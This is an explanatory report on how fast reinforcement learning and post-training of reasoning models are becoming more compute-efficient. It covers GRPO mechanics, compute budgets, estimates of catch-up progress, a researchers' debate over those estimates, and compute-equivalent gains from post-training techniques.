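# Prospects for algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning and post-training of reasoning models

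## How is a reasoning model trained, and what counts as an efficiency gain?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model, R1, four months later. Developers make such models by further training an ordinary language model, largely with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems, a program marks the attempts, and the training adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely.

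Training with more computing power, or compute, generally produces a better model. Better methods also improve models by getting more out of the same compute, and this is called algorithmic progress. Researchers have found that it has been fast for ordinary language models, but they have no settled figure for the newer kind of training used for reasoning models. Whether that training will improve as quickly is an open question. The answer affects how far AI can advance on a given stock of chips and how soon a second developer can afford to build what the first has built.

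### From next-word prediction to reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training after that. Researchers also use "base model" more loosely to mean the model a given post-training stage starts from.

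Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now from prompts paired with good responses, which for a reasoning model include the reasoning steps. Many developers follow this with preference training, which trains the model to favor the better of two responses. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's output.

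RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* points out that this also saves compute, because a reward model is usually about as large as the language model itself.

Developers combine these stages in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR without SFT. It reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on a few thousand example conversations, then ran RL, a second round of SFT, and more RL. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 Think with SFT, then preference training, then RLVR, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains at each stage.

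### One problem, eight attempts

In *Lecture 5* of his course on post-training, Nathan Lambert uses a problem small enough to follow by hand. The task is to add all the primes below 20, which sum to 77.

An RL step begins with the model generating a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts from the first token to the final answer. They differ because the model chooses each token with some randomness. Suppose it generates eight rollouts, and two reach the correct answer, 77. One counts 1 as a prime and gets 78, another leaves out 2 and gets 75, and the other four go wrong in other ways. A short program extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with 77 and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. The program checks only the final answer, so a rollout that counted 9 as a prime and left out 2 and 7 would also get 77 and receive a reward of 1.

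The training now has to turn eight rewards into a small change in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The policy-gradient formula, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, gives the direction of the change:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the model's average reward, $\theta$ is its weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the token $a_t$ given the text so far, $s_t$. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction in which to change the weights to make the token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ scales this change and, when negative, reverses it, making the token less likely.

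The raw reward could serve as the advantage, but the resulting estimate is noisy, because it depends on which handful of attempts the model happened to generate. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward to expect on this problem, reduces the noise and leaves the average direction as it was. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from the group itself. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$,

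$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. With two successes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43.

| Outcome | Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update pushes up the probability of every token in a correct rollout with equal strength, including tokens that contributed nothing. It pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong rollout, also equally but less strongly. This changes the model's weights slightly, and the next step uses new problems and new rollouts from the updated model.

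If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing and the compute used for the attempts is wasted. This kind of RL therefore needs problems that the model solves sometimes but not always. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare outcomes. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, while four successes get 1 each. Some later variants omit this division.

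Real training runs repeat the step thousands of times. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts on each of 32 questions per step and took 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million rollouts. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and late in training the limit was 65,536.

### Where the compute goes

Generating the text accounts for most of the cost of training. A model writes one token at a time, since each depends on those before it, whereas the update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. The update needs about three times as many arithmetic operations per token, but generation uses the chips so inefficiently that it still takes far longer.

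*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured energy use at each stage of Olmo 3's training. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87% of the energy used in preference training and RLVR together. The chips that computed the updates sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. Lambert, who worked on the model, puts its generation compute at 5 to 14 times its training compute. A recipe can therefore save compute by needing fewer rollouts, keeping them shorter, or producing them faster. Producing them faster may reduce chip-hours without reducing the number of arithmetic operations, so whether it counts as an efficiency gain depends on which of the two is measured.

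RL used a modest share of the compute for Olmo 3. The final 32B Think run used about 97,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on preference training and RLVR, compared with 1.12 million on the stages from pretraining through SFT. Morrison and colleagues attribute 17% of compute across the whole Olmo 3 family to RL, counting experiments and failed runs.

Frontier labs now seem to use more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The estimate comes from outside the labs and is rough for the later quarters, but it would have to be badly wrong for RL to be a minor use of compute. Longer tasks also increase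 the compute that RL needs. In one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout took 7 minutes on maths and science problems and 93 minutes on software engineering.

### Thinking time and repeated attempts

A reasoning model's score depends on both its training and its inference compute, the compute used when the finished model answers. The effects of the two can be hard to separate. During RL, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its answers also grew steadily longer. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the length limit at step 8,200. Sampling several answers per question and keeping the most common one then raised accuracy to 86.7% with no further training.

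Part of the improvement from RL therefore came from the model using more inference compute on each question. A comparison between two training methods is fair only if the resulting models use similar amounts of inference compute or the comparison accounts for the difference.

Repeated attempts have a measure of their own. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is known as pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating $n$ attempts at a problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and working out how often a random draw of $k$ attempts would include at least one of them:

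$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The score on a test is the average over its problems. For the prime-number problem, with two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula, $1 - (1 - 0.25)^4$, which gives 68%, is biased.

Scores at large values of $k$ overstate a model's ability in one respect, because they assume that someone can recognise the right attempt. One of the coding models in the same paper solved 37.7% of its test problems with a single attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts when the tests were available to pick out a correct one. When it had to submit only the attempt, out of the hundred, to which it had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

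### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

For a fixed training method, capability rises with training compute, so a developer can move up the curve by using more compute. Algorithmic progress shifts the curve to the left, so that the same capability takes less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea this way and counts better training data as well as better algorithms, since both reduce the compute needed.

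Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat the curve as a straight line once compute is on a logarithmic scale. In slightly different notation,

$$C = m \log F + b$$

where $C$ is capability, $F$ is training compute, $m$ is the slope and $b$ reflects the quality of the methods. If better methods raise $b$ by $\Delta b$, a developer with a fixed budget gains $\Delta b$ in capability. A developer with a fixed target instead sees the compute requirement fall by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / m}$.

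If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and a new one needs 25, the efficiency gain is fourfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. A developer who uses 100 units with the new method therefore has an effective compute of 400, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. Researchers can similarly express the benefit of a post-training technique as its compute-equivalent gain, the amount of extra pretraining that would produce the same improvement.

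The new curve often doesn't run parallel to the old one, so a quoted efficiency gain means little without the scale at which it was measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend strongly on scale. In one of its comparisons, which Epoch AI reproduces, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

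The speed of progress can also mean different things. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in December 2025, distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a level of performance that some model has already reached. Researchers can calculate it from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is the rise in the best performance attainable with a fixed compute budget as methods improve. It is much harder to observe because researchers have to estimate what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's budget, mostly by extrapolating from smaller runs.

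Distillation can reduce the compute needed to match existing capabilities without raising the capabilities that a given amount of compute can reach. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model. A small student can come close to its teacher's scores with a fraction of the compute, which looks like rapid catch-up, especially as the usual accounting omits the teacher's own compute. But the student needs a teacher, so, as Epoch AI observes, if nobody has yet trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations, distillation does not allow anyone to reach higher capabilities with the same $10^{25}$.

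Post-training can become more efficient in three ways. An RL recipe can reach a given score with fewer rollouts or less compute per rollout, a student model can learn more from a teacher with the same compute, and the finished model can use fewer tokens for the same accuracy. Savings in one area can lead to savings in another. A model that reasons in half as many tokens also needs less compute per rollout during RL, and some recent recipes use RL to train a specialist for each domain and then distil the specialists into a single model.

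In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the pretraining compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. They deliberately excluded post-training, so their estimate serves as a benchmark for asking whether RL, distillation and answer-time methods are improving as quickly, and whether they can keep doing so. Epoch AI considers the rate of post-training progress one of the field's major open problems because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for post-training.

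## How fast has AI training as a whole become more efficient?

Ho and colleagues reported in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3× a year. Estimates that include some post-training are mostly higher, with headline figures from 6× to about 60× a year. Some of the difference is real, because the newer estimates include techniques that the older one left out. The rest comes from measuring something slightly different, usually catch-up progress, and from having data on very few models.

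### Where the figure of 3× comes from

Ho and colleagues estimated progress from published results, rather than measuring it directly by training models of several sizes with the methods of each year since 2012 and comparing how much compute they needed. They collected more than 400 language models and kept 231 for which they knew the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and a score on one of three standard text collections. The score, called the loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

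They then fitted a formula to these scores. In simplified notation,

$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $t$ the years since a reference date. The other letters are constants that the fit determines. Without the exponentials this is an ordinary scaling law, in which the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. The exponentials stand for progress: with each passing year, the same parameters and the same data do the work of a larger number. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so effective compute grows at the combined rate $g_N + g_D$. The preferred version of the formula gave a doubling time for effective compute of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year.

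The 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. Anson Ho, one of the paper's lead authors, reported in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI that a refit on updated data widened this range to between 1.5× and 64×. The formula also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that the resulting bias could mean growth is as much as nine times slower than estimated.

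The formula also assumes that each year's progress saves the same proportion of compute for small models as for large ones, and this assumption turned out to matter more. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The few that relaxed this assumption predicted held-out results almost as well as the version they chose, so they could not really tell from their data whether it holds.

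### From predicting text to passing tests

Skill at predicting Wikipedia text says little about post-training, whose benefits show up in the answers a model gives. Benchmark scores capture those benefits, but most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and fitted

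$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can then have comparable capabilities without ever having taken the same test. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

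Converting capability into an efficiency gain depends on the slope $m$ from the straight-line relation in the previous section. Estimating $m$ requires a family of models that differ in size but share one recipe. Only three families had enough data, all Meta's Llama models, and their average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, the term for the quality of methods rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

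The slope is the least reliable part of this estimate. The slopes for Llama and Llama 2 imply rates of 5× and 4×, while the slope for Llama 3.1 implies 20×, and the paper found no explanation for the difference. Uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1× (no progress) and 50×. Fitting one slope to every model with a compute estimate gives only 2.7×, but this probably understates progress. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

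The same calculation gives one of the few estimates of progress at the frontier. If training compute were held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, roughly half the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

As a check that didn't use the formula, the 2025 paper also looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The yearly reductions in compute ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The paper describes this method as unreliable and puts it in an appendix.

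### Drawing a line through five models

Aaron Scher thought the simple method deserved more trust and used it as the main method in his December 2025 analysis of catch-up progress. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then an average of ten benchmarks.

He starts with a score, say 30, and lists every model that reached at least that score in order of release. He keeps the first model, then each later one that used less training compute than any before it. At this score, 31 models qualified and he kept five. He plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fits a straight line. The compute given by the line falls by a factor of about 7 over the eight and a half months between the first and last of the five models, a rate of 17× per year.

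Repeating this at other levels gives very different answers.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | First and last release | Fitted fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1× |

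The line for a score of 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The two companies had made different choices; as Scher points out, nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress in that week. Without Grok 3, the line still gives a rate of over 3,000× a year, because the remaining models also span only a few months.

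Annualising a short window makes this much worse. Scher's main analysis excludes models with uncertain compute estimates, including xAI's Grok 4. If they are included, the line for level 50 starts with Grok 4 and falls about 700-fold in nine weeks. That is equivalent to a $2.65 \times 10^{16}$-fold reduction over a year, whereas the main analysis found 2.1× at the same level. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem with GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. A careless calculation would therefore find progress of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, times a year.

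Scher handled the problem by averaging across levels, giving most weight to those with many models on the line and none to levels of 50 and above. The weighted average was 57×, which he rounds to 60×, and the unweighted median was 16×. Using only the most reliable compute estimates lowered these to 47× and 13×. His own overall estimate was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Two models from Alibaba make the result easier to believe. Qwen2.5-72B took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train by Scher's estimate. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ and scored higher. That elevenfold saving is equivalent to 47× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model, and it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. At Scher's preferred prices, it cost roughly eleven times as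 much to run, which offset some of the saving in training.

### What Shah disputed, and what he withdrew

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the 2025 index paper, challenged the analysis in a public exchange with Scher. He first argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the result. He said both were easy to catch up with because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but noted that the average had still dropped a lot for the removal of two models.

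He still thought the method was unreliable, because it gives 1.2× at one level and 19,000× at another, depending partly on which compute estimates the analyst includes. Scher replied that he distrusted any exact figure because of this spread, but that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed.

Shah also argued that the estimates may be too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Scher agreed with both points. They differed more over reasoning models. Scher counted reasoning training as progress, like any other improvement in method, including the switch to transformers. Shah replied that the purpose of measuring catch-up is to learn what a given result costs. Training compute used to be a good stand-in for that cost, but a reasoning model can cost little to train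 and a lot to run. Scher considered the cost of running models small enough to ignore for many purposes, especially when the concern is misuse. Shah thought it mattered for the economically useful tasks that current models do.

The disagreement between Shah and Scher was limited. Shah agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up progress, and called 16× to 26×, the rates at levels 30 to 40, reasonable or maybe slightly high as a measure of how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score is falling. Their forecasts were also close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a score of 65.9 on 29 September 2025 with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Shah predicted that a year later the model reaching 65 with the least compute would need about $3 \times 10^{23}$, a 13-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from $6 \times 10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$. Scher's central forecast was $1.9 \times 10^{23}$,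 a 20-fold reduction.

The date has passed, but the forecast cannot be settled as written because the index's scale has changed. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that version 4.0 made the tests harder and that the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the mix of tests again to favour agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. On the scale used in early August, the best model scored 63, so no model had reached 65 at any price. The index has since moved to version 5.0.1, which has nine tests.

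The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough substitute. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 144.99 on this index and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a small model that Alibaba released in April 2026, at 145.03, give or take about three points. Epoch AI gives no training compute for the Qwen model, but it uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, much like Qwen3-30B-A3B. If it also took about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train, it would fall inside both forecasters' intervals with five months to spare. That would fit a rate of 10× or more a year, though this comparison relies on a guess about the compute and uses a different set of tests.

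### Gains that grow with scale

All these rates describe how much less compute a later model needs, but they don't show whether researchers keep finding new improvements or keep getting more out of old ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies from 2012 to 2023.

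The researchers trained small models with one component changed at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) or the way the model keeps track of word order. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings gave 21.7×, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9× as efficient as the starting point, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after including published estimates for changes the researchers had not tested, the total was under 100×.

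Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose value grows with compute. The first was the move to transformers from LSTMs, the older design in the previous section's comparison. The efficiency gap between the two widens with compute, and extrapolating it gives 77× at 2017 compute levels and 352× at 2023 levels. The second was a correction to the balance between model size and training data. A 2020 scaling law had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and the waste grew with the compute budget. Fixing this was worth another 3.7× by 2023.

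With the smaller changes included, the total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer who had stayed at $10^{16}$ operations would have gained only about 20×, less than hardware improved over a decade. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. A modest error in the measured slopes would change them considerably.

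If this account is right, the yearly rate of efficiency growth depends on the baseline. Suppose developers adopt a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of the network for each token, and then change only the amount of compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Steady growth relative to an LSTM therefore doesn't guarantee that developers are still inventing new algorithms.

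It also means that progress could slow if compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the paper with larger totals, calculates that holding compute at $10^{18}$ operations would have lengthened the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to 13. Forethought adds that future progress need not be slower, since larger budgets may allow improvements that nobody could have noticed at smaller ones. It suspects that RL with verifiable rewards is also strongly scale-dependent, because small models may succeed too rarely to learn from it and tend to level off sooner. But nobody has measured how the saving changes with compute for RL, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

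### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge instead attributes most of the progress to better training data. He observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Meta's much older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. He attributes the difference to Qwen3's training data, which included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering aimed at the abilities that benchmarks test, whereas Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages. He also points to how much labs pay for data, noting that the suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion.

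Millidge said he was arguing from experience and had no detailed evidence. He proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see whether the designs or the data made the difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, ran a very similar test. It trained model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, on public datasets from the same years and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data made training 12× more efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7× more efficient.

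Together, the two gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the period. That is well below both 3× a year and the 44× total from multiplying the separate gains. According to the study, its small models probably miss improvements that help only at scale. The study also left out synthetic data and expert-written material, which are central to Millidge's argument. But careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which can train on a lot of mediocre text without harm. The result supports Millidge on small-scale pretraining but doesn't settle the question for frontier models.

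Both kinds of gain count as algorithmic progress here, but they differ in what it would take to sustain them. A new optimizer costs almost nothing to copy, whereas expert-written problems and RL environments (simulated tasks with automatic marking) cost money for each new skill. Data aimed at benchmarks can also raise scores more than general ability, which would make every estimate based on benchmarks too high. Millidge sees RL as partly a success of data, because it began to work once pretrained models were good enough for some of their attempts to earn reward.

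### A best guess, and a bend in the curve

Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, gives weight to both explanations but doubts that either fully makes sense. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not radically different. Scale-dependent gains could explain some of this. But capabilities also rose quickly in the year before he wrote, when training compute grew little, and better data seems a more natural explanation for that rise.

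Ho's best guess is nevertheless that training as a whole, including post-training, becomes 10× more efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The pretraining estimates and several individual comparisons suggest that efficiency grows severalfold a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a standard test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Ho's guess is higher because none of these estimates fully captures post-training. He did not derive it from a formula, and says it might change from one day to the next.

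The best evidence of a speed-up comes from measures of capability that aren't adjusted for compute. In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier of their index and found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method finds a break in an average of 38% of trials on artificial data that contain none, so this result alone is not strong evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found the same break in a longer run of data, with growth rising from about 8 to about 15 points a year on the rescaled index, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research group METR, also sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI finds that since the release of o1, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for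 the best other models.

The timing suggests that reasoning training was responsible for much of this, even though the fitted break comes five months before o1. It is harder to tell how much of it came from greater efficiency. If training compute had grown at a constant rate throughout, and the slope of 0.168 applied, the steeper line would imply an extra gain of about 7× a year from better methods. But labs were also putting more compute into RL, most of it undisclosed, and letting their models use far more compute to answer each question. Both would raise the index without improving efficiency.

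## How much extra pretraining is post-training worth?

Comparing a model with and without a post-training technique shows what that technique contributes, which benchmark indices can't do. The improvement can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which pretraining compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. The CEG was between 5× and 30× for most techniques that researchers examined in 2023 and around 10× for the first reasoning models, but both figures come mostly from benchmarks that suit the techniques.

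### Reading the gain off a curve

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring post-training gains in equivalent pretraining compute because points on different benchmarks aren't comparable. Ten extra points on a maths test may take far more progress than ten on a test of general knowledge. Pretraining compute is a usable common unit because increasing it raises scores on most benchmarks in a fairly regular way.

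The calculation starts with a family of models that differ mainly in pretraining compute. An S-shaped curve fitted to their scores gives the score to expect at any amount of compute. The analyst then finds the point where the curve reaches the improved model's score. If $C$ is the compute that went into the original model and $C'$ is the compute at that point,

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that the curve runs as follows.

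| Pretraining compute (operations) | Score on the curve |
|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 38% |
| $3.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 50% |
| $10^{26}$ | 62% |
| $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ | 73% |
| $10^{27}$ | 82% |

A model pretrained with $10^{25}$ operations scores 38%. RL raises its score to 62%, which pretraining alone would reach only at $10^{26}$ operations, so RL is worth 10× more pretraining compute. If the RL itself added 20% to the compute used, the total was $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and the net gain was about 8×.

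The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends as much on how steeply benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute as on the technique. On a benchmark where scores rise half as steeply, the same jump from 38% to 62% would be worth 100× the pretraining compute. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, consider this a serious flaw, because a very large CEG may only mean that pretraining does little for the skill. If pretraining does nothing for the skill, no finite CEG exists. The larger model in the comparison may also be impossible to build. Epoch AI points out that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4.

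### Tools, prompts and fine-tuning before o1

Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that predate reasoning models and sorted them into five kinds, with one example of each in the table. Scaffolding here means a program that structures a model's work and passes information between copies of it.

| Kind | Example | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
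| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20× on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that gives sub-tasks to copies of itself | Over 10× on a coding test | None | 80× |
| Choosing between solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26× on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
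| Better data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | 10× on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the survey, puts the typical gain between 5× and 30× on relevant benchmarks. The one-time compute required was below 10% of pretraining compute in every case and often below 0.1%. Most techniques did not change the compute needed per answer, but some of the larger gains came from generating far more text per question.

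Davidson and colleagues' survey used scores from other papers rather than new experiments. They usually had too few scores to fit a curve, so they looked for an improved model that beat a larger one without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain at over 20×. But GPT-3 belonged to a different model family and was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, a common fault at the time. Some of the factor of 20 therefore reflects GPT-3's inefficiency.

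Gains also varied widely between tasks. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, had a CEG of over 3,900 at following instructions but gained nothing on many standard language tests. Extra pretraining tends to help with almost everything, so a technique with a CEG of 5 on one benchmark is rarely as useful overall as five times as much pretraining.

Published figures are probably too high as well, because researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique works best. In the paper that introduced step-by-step prompting, the technique was worth over 9× as much pretraining on many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues estimated only about 1.5× on several tasks, using results from a later paper whose models were trained on a more suitable amount of text.

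### What the first reasoning models gained

In August 2025, Epoch AI applied the same calculation to reasoning models. It fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT series and treated o1 as GPT-4o with reasoning training added. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 did as well as the curve predicts GPT-4o would have done with about nine times the pretraining compute.

Epoch AI repeated this on two sets of competition maths problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other versions of o1 and o3. It considered the pairing of o3 with GPT-4o the most doubtful, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead. For Anthropic, it compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was essentially the older one with reasoning training. The only support for this assumption is that Anthropic described Claude 3.7,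 with extended thinking switched off, as an upgraded Claude 3.5.

The estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central figure of about 10×. Epoch AI thought that reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to each model's training compute, so even a 3× gain would have been large relative to the extra compute used. It also suggested that, at least on these benchmarks, reasoning training gave a larger gain than the transformer did. That comparison now looks doubtful, because Gundlach and colleagues later extrapolated that the transformer's advantage is far above 10× at modern compute levels.

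The method has two errors that bias the estimate in opposite directions. Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, which makes the fitted curve too steep and the estimated gain from reasoning too small. The reasoning models also wrote much longer answers, and the calculation ignores the extra compute this took, which makes the estimated gain too large. Most other developers had too few models to repeat the calculation. Even DeepSeek's V3 and R1, an obvious pair, are hard to compare because V3 had already been trained on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

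Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark for which it had both. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others. They had little advantage in guessing where a photograph was taken or in writing fiction.

Ease of marking probably explains some of this, since RL needs a clear signal of success and developers have concentrated on maths and code. It doesn't explain everything, because o1 also beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers, even though GPT-4.5 is known for good writing and was probably trained with more compute. But most benchmarks use self-contained questions with checkable answers, so the share of real work that gains little from reasoning training could be well above 10%.

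### Better reasoning or more of it

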